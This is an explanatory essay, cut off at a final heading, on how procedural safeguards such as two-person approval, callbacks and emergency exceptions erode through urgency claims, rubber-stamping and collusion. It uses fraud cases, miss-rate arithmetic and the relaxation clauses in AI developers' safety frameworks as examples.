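# How procedural safeguards erode through urgency exceptions, rubber-stamping and collusion

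## What a procedural safeguard is and how its strength is measured

A procedural safeguard is a fixed rule about how people must make a decision, and it applies regardless of what the decision-maker believes. Banks, hospitals and nuclear plants rely on such rules, usually alongside training and technical defenses.

A payment request illustrates the parts of a procedural safeguard. An accounts clerk receives an email from the chief executive, who wants $400,000 sent to a new supplier today. Before the clerk can release the money, company rules require her to call the chief executive on the number in the company directory, and the finance manager must then examine the request and add a second signature. The person who wants the payment is the *requester*. The clerk and the manager are *reviewers*, the people whose approval the rule requires, and the phone call and the signature are the *checks*.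 The rule also has an *urgency exception*, a clause that waives some or all of the checks when someone says time is short. In this case, if a payment cannot wait, the finance manager may approve it alone, without the call. An *AI agent*, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, can also be a requester or a reviewer.

The email in this example is a common form of *social engineering*, which means getting access, money or data by deceiving people rather than breaking software. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this crime in 2025 and about $3.05 billion in losses, or roughly $123,000 per complaint.

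In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced a more elaborate case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), alleging that three people stole about $129 million by impersonating executives and lawyers. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the defendants emailed accounting staff in the chief executive's name, asked for help with a confidential transaction, and arranged a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes image. The supposed executive then sent the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the defendants also impersonated, for wire transfer instructions.

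Each step of the alleged scheme depended on deceiving someone. An employee who hears what sounds like her chief executive on the phone has good reason to believe the caller, and training her to be suspicious helps only as far as she can tell a false voice from a real one. A rule that a clerk cannot pay alone blocks every manipulation that relies on convincing only her, because she cannot send the money even if she fully believes the caller. This protection lasts only while she has no power to waive the rule. If she may decide that a payment is too urgent to wait for the required call, the protection depends on her beliefs again, and the deceiver only has to convince her that the payment is also urgent.

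### The main kinds of safeguard and what they assume

*Two-person approval* requires two authorized people to agree before an action goes ahead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it, under the name dual authorization, in its catalog of security controls as a defense against insiders. Two-person approval depends on the two people judging separately and not colluding. *Collusion* is an agreement between reviewer and requester, or among reviewers, to let through what the rule should stop. *NIST SP 800-53* (G5 Cybersecurity) suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

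*Separation of duties* divides a job among different people, so that whoever adds a supplier to the payment system does not also approve that supplier's invoices. NIST's version, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, also keeps staff who manage access rights out of the audit function. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which means the safeguard can still fail if people who hold different parts of the job work together.

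A *callback* checks a request through contact details the reviewer already held, not ones supplied by the requester. JD Supra's *Business Email Compromise*, a summary of FBI advice from May 2017, recommends using previously known numbers. In the $129 million case, an employee who contacted the "lawyer" may have felt she was verifying the deal, but the false executive had chosen the lawyer for her. A callback depends on an accurate directory, an honest person answering, and the reviewer actually making the call.

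In the same advice, the FBI recommends a waiting period for international transfers to allow extra time to verify the request. JD Supra notes that fraudulent requests often arrive at the end of a business day or week, to coincide with the close of business at international banks. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check the request, because an unexamined payment will still go out when the waiting period ends.

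A *checklist* lists steps that a person must complete and usually record, as in an operating theater or an aircraft cockpit. It relies on people ticking only the steps they have performed, so it guards better against forgetfulness than against deceit.

In an *independent audit*, someone outside the chain of approval examines decisions, usually after they are made. It depends on the auditors seeing the real records and owing nothing to the people whose work they examine. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in hazardous industries, distinguishes checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal one, and points out that a revealed error must still be correctable. An audit in March cannot stop a payment made in January, although the prospect of an audit may deter an insider.

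Checks with similar names can differ a good deal in strength. Watson and Sides collected definitions from nuclear power and health care. In independent verification, a second person, separated from the first by time and distance, confirms the result. In a peer check, two colleagues stand side by side and agree on an action before one of them takes it. Either check can leave two signatures on a form. Watson and Sides also report that industry remains confident in such checks despite a lack of evidence that they work, so the percentages below illustrate the logic rather than measure the effect of a second signature.

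### The arithmetic of the miss rate

The *miss rate* of a check is the share of bad requests that it lets through. A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are bad. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. Frauds that get through may never be discovered, so an organization can measure the miss rate with a *seeded test*, in which it places known bad items among the real ones to see whether the reviewer catches them.

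Take two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad requests. If they are independent, the manager misses a tenth of what the clerk let through, and together they miss 1%. Now suppose that in 20% of cases they share the same blind spot, so that whatever the clerk misses the manager misses too. In those cases the manager adds nothing and the pair misses 10%. In the other 80% the pair misses 1%. Overall they miss

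0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%,

nearly three times the figure for independent reviewers. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would bring the total down only to 2.08%, and no number of further signatures could push it below 2%.

Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have used the same calculation for over four decades, in a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its equations as one formula. The second reviewer's miss rate on requests that the first has missed is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*, where *k* is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently and *a* is the degree of dependence between the two. THERP has five fixed levels of *a*. If the first reviewer's miss rate and *k* are both 10%, the five levels give the following results.

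| Degree of dependence (*a*) | Second reviewer's miss rate after the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (0%) | 10% | 1% |
| Low (5%) | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate (14.3%) | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| The example above (20%) | 28% | 2.8% |
| High (50%) | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete (100%) | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park point out that the values of *a* in THERP never had a documented technical basis. They tried to estimate some from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor, by counting how often a failure at one action occurred together with a failure at a later one. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions in a pair. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about two separate reviewers, but they give a reason to be wary of assuming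 that failures are independent.

The handbook behind THERP, which the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, issued in draft in 1980, already described full independence between a worker and an equally accurate checker as "most unusual". With full independence, the chance that both miss an error is simply the product of their miss rates. Dependence grows when people are alike in status, training and responsibility, and when their tasks fall close together in time and space. The handbook's example of complete dependence is a customer who brings a tax preparer a false but believable record of expenses. The fabrication passes however good the preparer's arithmetic is, because all the data come from the customer.

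Two reviewers who read the same forged invoice are in the tax preparer's position. Their 10% miss rates may hold for ordinary errors, which one reviewer can miss and the other catch, but not for a forgery good enough to fool both. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a guide to a related method, trace dependence to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. A change of crew or a long gap does not guarantee a fresh view, since a whole organization can share the mistake. New information from any source can break the dependence, unless people explain it away. Whaley and Kelly were writing about reactor operators, but their reasoning also explains why a callback is particularly valuable. It adds a fact that the requester did not supply, which a second signature on the same paperwork does not do.

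These calculations all assume that every request takes the same path. Under the urgency exception, one hurried reviewer decides. Suppose this reviewer misses 40% of bad requests. An attacker who can choose between paths will use the weakest one open, so the safeguard is only as strong as that path. Fraudsters can claim urgency and have a 40% chance of getting through, however rarely honest staff use the exception. An average miss rate would understate this risk. If honest staff use the exception for one payment in 100, and fraudulent requests arrived by the two paths in the same proportion, the overall miss rate would be 0.99 × 2.8% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 3.2%.

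Organizations have real reasons to allow urgency exceptions. An earlier NIST wording, which survives in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, waived two-person approval when public or environmental safety required an immediate response. The later wording is more cautious and tells organizations to consider the risk that two-person approval poses in such cases. Technology companies likewise answer some emergency data requests from police without the usual legal process. But an urgency exception removes checks in response to pressure to hurry, which is also a sign of fraud. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* advises people to be especially wary of a requester who presses them to act quickly.

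The number of attempts also matters. If a safeguard misses 1% of attempts, about ten in a thousand independent attempts would succeed. The defendants in the $129 million case allegedly targeted thousands of companies. At a miss rate of 40%, three independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success.

### Attacks on a decision and attacks on the procedure

A rule can fail while it officially remains in force. Taking the easier path raises the attacker's chance from 2.8% to 40%. A rule can also fail through *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests, nearly all harmless, keep coming. This can lead to *rubber-stamping*, which means approving requests without examining them, for whatever reason. If the finance manager rubber-stamps, the pair misses 10%, the same as the clerk alone.

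The second check can also lapse without any attacker. In *normalization of deviance*, a group comes to accept breaches of its own rule because nothing has gone wrong. Once the manager's signature has become optional in practice, the miss rate is again 10%. Finally, an attacker can subvert the review by collusion or by *co-option*. Co-option means getting a reviewer to serve the requester's interest, or taking the reviewer's place, without any agreement to break the rule. If the manager is on the attacker's side, only the clerk's check remains, with its 10% miss rate, and if the clerk is too, no check remains.

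A signed form looks the same whether the manager who approved it was tired or bribed, but the two problems call for different remedies. A seeded test plants bad requests among the real ones to see whether the manager catches them. This may expose a tired manager, but a bribed one can easily pass by catching every bad request except the briber's.

In an attack on a decision, the attacker tries to win one approval under the existing rule, with a better forgery or a more convincing voice. In an *attack on the procedure*, the attacker tries to change, suspend or get round the rule, or to choose who applies it. Examples include persuading the company to raise the sum that triggers a second signature, installing an ally as finance manager, and faking an emergency to suspend the checks, even for only one payment.

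Removing a safeguard can help fraudsters more than getting past it once. A forged invoice that gets through yields one payment, and the next forgery still has only a 2.8% chance of success. If the company abolishes the second signature, every later bad request has a 10% chance, including requests from fraudsters who had no part in the change. A fraudster may not need to lie about any payment to get the second signature abolished, since the complaint that it slows the business down can be true.

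## How impostors use urgency exceptions

An impostor can sometimes get around a company's safeguards by claiming an urgency exception that its rules already contain. The best-documented example is the *emergency data request*, in which police say someone is in immediate danger and ask a technology company for a user's details without a court order. Criminals have been sending companies false requests of this kind since at least January 2021.

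### What the emergency route waives

US police who want to know who owns an account, or which internet addresses it has used, must normally send the company a warrant or subpoena. According to Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about computer crime, almost all large technology companies have staff who review these demands. The companies usually comply if the documents are in order and the email comes from a real police domain. The documents matter because the company can check them with the court, which the requester does not control.

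An emergency data request needs no court documents. The federal statute, which FindLaw reproduces, bars providers from giving customer records to a government body. They may do so, but don't have to, if the provider "in good faith, believes" that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The legal test for an emergency request is therefore the reviewer's belief, so an impostor only has to convince her.

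Usually the only remaining check is whether the message came from a police address. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and their addresses end in .gov, .us, .org or even .com, as TechSpot notes. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs that there is no validated master list of the people entitled to make these requests. To confirm the emergency itself, the reviewer would have to find the right station and reach an officer who knows the case, and if the claim is true, someone may die during the delay.

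Companies therefore tend to comply. In a follow-up a month later, Krebs on Security (2022) compiled figures from the companies' own transparency reports.

| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Share answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Second half of 2021 | About 35,000 | 91% |
| Meta | First half of 2021 | 21,700 | Almost 80% |
| AT&T | Second half of 2021 | Nearly 19,000 | 95% |
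| Snapchat (US requests) | Second half of 2021 | 2,085 | 59% |
| Apple | Second half of 2020 | 1,162 | 93% |

No company published the number of false requests it received, so these figures don't measure the share of false requests that got through. Snapchat's figure shows that a large company can turn down many emergency requests, but not whether it turned down the right ones.

### False officers from 2021 to 2026

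In March 2022 Krebs reported that Discord, a messaging platform, had answered a false request for the internet address history of accounts linked to an 18-year-old in Indiana. The sender had broken into a real police account. Discord said it had verified that the request came from a genuine source and learned of the break-in only later. Its check confirmed that the account belonged to the police but could not show who was using it or whether anyone was in danger.

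Larger companies had made the same mistake. Apple and Meta handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, a Bloomberg story that ran in the South China Morning Post. A later Bloomberg report, summarized by the technology site SoyaCincau, added Google, Snap and Twitter to the list. Criminals had used the data to blackmail and sexually extort users, including minors.

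Sellers soon offered to submit false requests for a fee. In 2021 a 14-year-old in Britain advertised them at $100 to $250 each. By 2024 another seller was asking $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request, with a refund if the company refused, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The higher price may mean companies had become harder to fool, although two advertisements are weak evidence.

A rise in such advertisements prompted the FBI to issue a notice to companies in November 2024, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*. It describes a criminal who sent PayPal a false request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement through which one country's authorities obtain evidence from another. The request cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code for verification, but PayPal denied it. The requester had supplied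 both the number and the code, so they proved nothing until someone checked them against an outside source.

In 2025, Charter Communications, a US internet provider, received an emailed emergency request from someone posing as an officer of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida. Within minutes, it sent back a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. TechSpot's account draws on an investigation by the magazine *Wired*, which interviewed a member of the group responsible. He said the job took 20 minutes and that his group had made as many as 500 such requests. He is the only source for the figure of 500, and Charter declined to comment.

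The group deceived Charter with a lookalike address and the names of real officers, without breaking into a police account. Because it claimed an emergency, it did not have to provide a court order, and the reviewer could examine only information that an outsider could copy. A callback to the sheriff's office could have exposed the fraud.

Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reported that Revolut, a British financial company with more than 80 million customers, had answered false emergency requests. The requests came from a legitimate government account, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud. According to notices that customers shared, the exposed data included passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories. The fraudsters appear to have targeted wealthy people, many of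 them in cryptocurrency businesses, and said they wanted Revolut to pay them to keep the data private. Revolut said that the fraud affected a limited number of customers.

### Password resets and payments

Help desks face a milder version of the same pressure, since their job is to get locked-out staff back to work quickly. In August 2023 someone posing as an employee of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, phoned the company's help desk, run by the contractor Cognizant. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, published by Today's General Counsel, agents had to verify callers through an internal identity system and notify relevant personnel after any reset. Clorox alleges that the caller got past every identity check twice in one day.

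Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes call transcripts from Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant. The caller says that he has no password and cannot connect, and the agent offers to provide one. According to the suit, the agents did not even ask for an employee number or a manager's name. CPO Magazine reported that Clorox is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for direct remediation. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services, which it reasonably performed. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead.

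If the transcripts are accurate, the caller succeeded by citing an everyday inconvenience rather than inventing an emergency. The agents could also reset a password without completing the identity check, so the safeguard depended on whether they chose to follow it.

Payment fraudsters often pose as a superior in a hurry. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were *deepfakes*, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers. The video call was not a callback, because the requester had arranged it rather than the employee.

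Reported losses from business email compromise have grown slowly. According to the FBI, they were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Complaints rose by about 16% in 2025, but the average loss per complaint was about 10% lower than in 2023. The totals exclude unreported losses and do not separate frauds that relied on urgency from the rest.

### The hospital telephone experiments

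Criminal cases show that reviewers sometimes give in to people who claim authority and press them to hurry, but not how often. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested how nurses on real hospital wards would respond to such pressure. A man the nurses did not know telephoned 22 of them separately, said he was a doctor, and asked each to give a patient 20 mg of "Astroten", a drug the researchers had invented. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The caller said that the matter was urgent and that he would sign the order later.

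Hospital rules forbade the nurses to do what he asked, and the drug was not on the approved list, but 21 of the 22 set out to give the dose. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of those who complied had noticed that the dose was too high and assumed that a doctor's order must be safe, while the others had not noticed. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching material, recounts that nurses who only read about the situation in a questionnaire did not expect many of their colleagues to comply. An organization that asks its staff whether they would fall for such a call may therefore learn little from their answers.

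In Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson's 1977 experiment, the caller gave the name of a real doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The nurses could talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of the 18 nurses (11%) prepared the overdose, compared with 95% in Hofling's study.

JoVE attributes the fall to the chance to discuss the order with others. Simply Psychology puts more weight on the nurses' knowledge of the drug, which gave them a reason to refuse that they could defend to a doctor. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Their study and Hofling's were also small. A reviewer of emergency data requests is closer to Hofling's nurses in how little she knows, because she has only what the requester tells her about the case. Her employer can at least make sure she does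 not have to decide alone.

### What it costs to grant, refuse or verify

Reviewers who give in to urgency are not necessarily being careless. Suppose that delaying a real emergency costs 100, in arbitrary units of harm, and granting a false one costs 10. Let *q* be the share of emergency claims that are genuine. A company that grants every claim without verification pays only for the false ones, and a company that sends every claim back to the ordinary route pays only for the real ones. The average costs per claim are

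granting: 10 × (1 − *q*)

refusing: 100 × *q*

The company does less harm by granting every claim than by refusing every claim whenever *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Granting them all would therefore be slightly better even if nine claims in ten were false. This is why urgency exceptions survive heavy abuse. Allison Nixon, of the security firm Unit 221B, told Bloomberg in 2022 that staff with the freedom to respond quickly had often "quietly saved lives".

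A callback gives the company a third choice. Suppose that it delays each genuine claim by an amount that costs 2, passes all of them in the end, and stops 95% of false ones. Its average cost is

verifying: 2 × *q* + 0.05 × 10 × (1 − *q*)

This is lower than the cost of unverified granting whenever *q* is below about 83%.

| Share of claims that are genuine (*q*) | Grant all | Refuse all | Call back |
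|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 3 | 70 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 1 | 90 | 1.85 |

The closest we have to a real value of *q* comes from Kodex, which runs a portal for police data requests. Kodex told Krebs on Security in 2024 that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had handled over 12 months, about 30%, failed a second check. If every failure was a fraud and every pass was genuine, *q* was about 70%, and a callback would roughly halve the harm. But a real officer may fail a check because nobody picked up the phone, and a good impostor may pass. The model also leaves out real officers who exaggerate the urgency of a case.

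The result depends on how quick and reliable the callback is. At a *q* of 70%, the callback stops being worthwhile once the delay costs more than about 4 per genuine claim. If impostors learn to defeat half of all callbacks, the average cost rises to 2.9, barely below the 3 for granting every claim.

A company's decision to call back also depends on whose harm it counts. A false grant mainly hurts the customer. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker* describes a woman whose address and phone logs Verizon gave to a man posing as a police officer, who then drove to an address armed with a knife. According to the digital rights group EFF, he had used the name of a nonexistent officer and an email service open to anyone. His request purported to be a search warrant, so the ordinary route can also fail when nobody checks the papers. If a company felt only a tenth of the harm from a false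 grant, callbacks would be worthwhile to it only when *q* was below 32%, so at 70% it would skip them.

Finally, *q* can change, because a company that calls back reliably will deter impostors and so raise the share of genuine claims. Once *q* passes 83%, the callback starts to look like a waste of time, although it may be the reason so few false claims arrive. If the company stops calling back, the impostors can return.

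### Callbacks, portals and their limits

Several organizations already recommend callbacks, but often as an option. In 2022 Apple's guidelines stated that the company "may" contact a requester's supervisor to confirm an emergency. The FBI advises companies to contact the sender and the originating authority if they become suspicious. This advice gives no protection if the impostor arouses no suspicion, and contacting the sender may reach the thief if the account was stolen. *Wired* obtained a recording, from the group behind the Charter fraud, of an Amazon employee calling to confirm a request. Since the group had the recording, the call had probably reached one of its members. Amazon said it blocked the impersonator after detecting irregularities.

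A large company can manage the work of calling back. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day. At ten minutes each, calling back on all of them would take about 6,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees over those six months. Reaching someone at a small police station at night is harder, and real emergencies have to wait in the meantime.

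Banks have an easier version of the problem because they can sometimes recall a payment, while a company cannot take back a home address it has disclosed. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The receiving bank had frozen that account after an earlier fraud, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the wire instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank issued a recall. Across all types of fraud in 2025, the FBI's recovery team helped freeze 58% of the money in the 3,900 incidents it handled.

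Portals replace email with registered accounts. Kodex, which the former FBI agent Matt Donahue founded in 2021, rates officials by their record of valid requests and lets client companies see whether an official has sent requests to others, so one company's bad experience can help protect the rest. By late 2024, 60 companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex, and it had suspended nearly 4,000 police users in a year. But when Kodex reviewed a directory of more than 700 companies, it found that over 80% still accepted requests by email, though Kodex has an interest in that finding.

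Stolen accounts can also defeat portals. The man who described the Charter fraud said his group had sent requests through Kodex from hacked police accounts before it was shut out. Ratings may even help such an attacker, because a stolen account keeps its owner's good record. An honest officer from a small department starts with a lower rating on a first request. Donahue said in 2022 that Kodex let such requests through with a warning while it tried to verify the emergency. This avoids delaying responses to real emergencies, but the reviewer must still decide under the same pressure.

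Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, considered a more centralized scheme in which the FBI would vouch for every police officer in the country. He doubted that the FBI could tell in real time whether a request really came from a small-town department. In November 2021 intruders used one of the FBI's own portals to send a false alert to thousands of police agencies from a real fbi.gov address. The same year, US senators introduced a bill that would have required digital signatures on court orders. That would make ordinary requests safer, but not emergency requests, which come without a court order.

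Companies can also limit what they release when a requester claims urgency. The US statute allows emergency disclosure only of information "relating to the emergency", and it is hard to imagine a threat to life that calls for the range of records Revolut's customers lost. Releasing less reduces the harm from a false grant without delaying anyone, even when the requester is using a stolen account. In the model, halving that harm from 10 to 5 lowers the expected harm of granting without verification to 1.5 when *q* is 70%, about the same as with the callback. But the limit offers little protection against a stalker seeking a home address, because police often need that information to reach someone in danger.

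## How lawful exceptions grow until they replace the rule

An exception can weaken a safeguard even when everyone who uses it is honest and entitled to do so. A doctor may be entitled to override the lock on a patient's file in an emergency, and a government agency may be entitled to skip a public consultation after a hurricane. But if the exception is quicker than the rule and nobody asks about it afterwards, people have little reason to return to the rule once the emergency is over.

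### When the exception pays

Let *s* be the time that an exception saves, *p* the chance that someone questions its use, and *c* the time it takes to answer the questions. A user who cares only about time will take the exception whenever

*s* > *p* × *c*

Suppose a doctor saves 5 minutes by overriding the lock, and answering the hospital's privacy office takes 2 hours. Overriding saves her time on average if the chance of being questioned is below 5/120, or about 4%. If the privacy office can look into 100 overrides a month, that chance is 10% when staff make 1,000 overrides a month, and it falls to 1% when they make 10,000. Above 2,400 overrides a month, overriding saves time on average even for someone with no good reason, and each further override makes questions less likely for everyone else.

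Real doctors also have consciences, and a good reviewer takes little of a doctor's time when the doctor has a sound reason. The model only explains how an exception can become the usual route without anyone deciding to abolish the rule.

In the payment example from the first section, if the urgency exception grows from 1% of payments to half of them, and bad requests split between the two routes in the same proportion as payments, the overall miss rate rises from about 3.2% to 21.4%.

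### Breaking the glass in hospital records

Hospitals usually limit which records staff can open based on their roles. But a patient may unexpectedly need help from someone whose role does not give access to the patient's record. Many systems therefore include a *break-glass* function, named after the pane over a fire alarm. The user overrides the limit, usually giving a reason, and the system logs the override.

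Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also so large, and so many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative, that nobody could realistically have audited it for misuse.

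Staff may override access limits often because the limits are too tight for their work, so frequent overrides don't prove snooping. Rostad and Edsberg suggested using the more informative reasons staff gave for overrides to find these limits. If a ward needs the same override every day, the hospital can add that access to the ordinary rule and keep the override for rare cases, which may make the log short enough to read. The study covers one record system and is 20 years old, so it shows that an exception can replace a rule but not how often this happens in hospitals today.

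### Skipping public comment on US rules

U.S. federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before they issue the final version. The good-cause exception lets an agency skip this step if it finds the step "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) explains that courts can review that finding. The agency must also state its reasons in the published rule, so each use is public from the start.

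The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has counted several times how often agencies issue rules without proposing them first. The figures below come from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (1998), GAO (2012) and GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), and cover major rules, which typically affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

| Period | Major rules | Issued without a prior proposal | Share |
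|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 61 | 11 | 18% |
| 2003–2010 | 568 | About 200 | 35% |
| January 2013 – January 2025 | 1,177 | 128 | 11% |

The latest count is narrower than the one before it, which may explain part of the fall from 35% to 11%. It includes only rules that agencies labeled "interim final", which take effect at once and invite comments afterwards, or "direct final", which take effect on a set date unless someone objects. Some rules in the table also skipped the proposal under other laws, without relying on good cause. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules without a proposal in the 2012 report, and for 82 of the 116 interim final rules (71%) in the 2026 report.

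These figures don't show an exception that grows without limit. Agencies have long routinely skipped the proposal for smaller rules. They did so for about half of the 4,658 final actions in 1997 and for 44% of some 30,000 nonmajor rules between 2003 and 2010. Most of the 1997 cases appeared to concern administrative or technical matters, on which the public may have had little to say.

Agencies issued more major rules by the interim and direct routes during the pandemic, a real emergency, but the increase did not last. They issued three to ten a year between 2013 and 2019, 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. From 2023 the number was back in roughly the earlier range. The exception may have shrunk again because major rules are few, public and open to challenge in court, but GAO did not test that explanation.

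Individual exceptions outlasted the surge. Agencies never issued a follow-up final rule for 64 (55%) of the 116 interim final rules, though some of these dealt with temporary programs and may not have needed one. Agencies issued final rules for the other 52, and in 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments.

Emergency rules also tended to skip more than one check. Only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules (33%) included information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the pandemic.

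Some claims of urgency rested on deadlines known in advance. In July 2021, several departments issued a joint rule against surprise medical bills, under a law that would apply from January 2022. They conceded that they might have been able to finish the full comment process by then, but said that insurers and others would not have had enough time to comply. This argument is reasonable, but an agency that starts late can make it about almost any deadline. GAO did not judge whether agencies were right to claim good cause.

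The exception may now be growing for a different reason. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without public comment wherever the good-cause exception allows it. Agencies previously had to decide that a case was unusual enough, but the memorandum makes the exception the preferred route for a whole class of decisions. The GAO count ends in January 2025, and the auditors say the longer-term effect is not yet known.

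### Relaxation clauses in AI safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the tests and protections a powerful model needs. The frameworks are largely voluntary, and each company writes its own. Two of them allow the company to take account of less careful rivals.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

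The last condition limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both follow it, neither can use the other's cuts to justify weaker safeguards than the other has. But how far safeguards can fall then depends on the least careful company in the market, which may have no such clause. According to Fortune (2025), the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to use the clause. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. The person with the strongest commercial reason to relax a safeguard can therefore approve relaxing it, and the decision stands unless the board later chooses to reverse it.

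OpenAI is not known to have announced any use of the clause. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards.

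Anthropic has changed its rule more deeply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the company's earlier policy included a commitment to pause. Under that policy, Anthropic was to apply the required protections whatever its rivals did. A rewrite in February 2026 split the policy into plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the industry. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

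Under this version, Anthropic can go ahead partly on the ground that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, an argument it calls a marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays "a major role" in a decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also explicitly approve it. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because the extra approval comes before the decision takes effect. However, the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so changing the rule may be easier than using the exception.

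The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic does not yet match their protections. Neither situation covers a close race against a rival with weak or unknown protections, which is Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the unconditional commitment. In that case, the company decides whether to delay.

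Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. The threshold is AI dramatically speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with the company's August assessment that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that five days later Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

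Anthropic is not known to have relied on the marginal-risk argument for a release. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause shows that a company with a flexible rule can still choose caution, but not what Anthropic would choose if a rival pulled ahead.

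### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review for "urgent military need", but not the legal review. Other senior officials request the waiver, so no single official can both request and grant it. But they all belong to the same department and are likely to share its view of what is urgent. No waiver is publicly known, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the directive does not require the department to publish waivers.

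### Why rules need exceptions, and how to limit them

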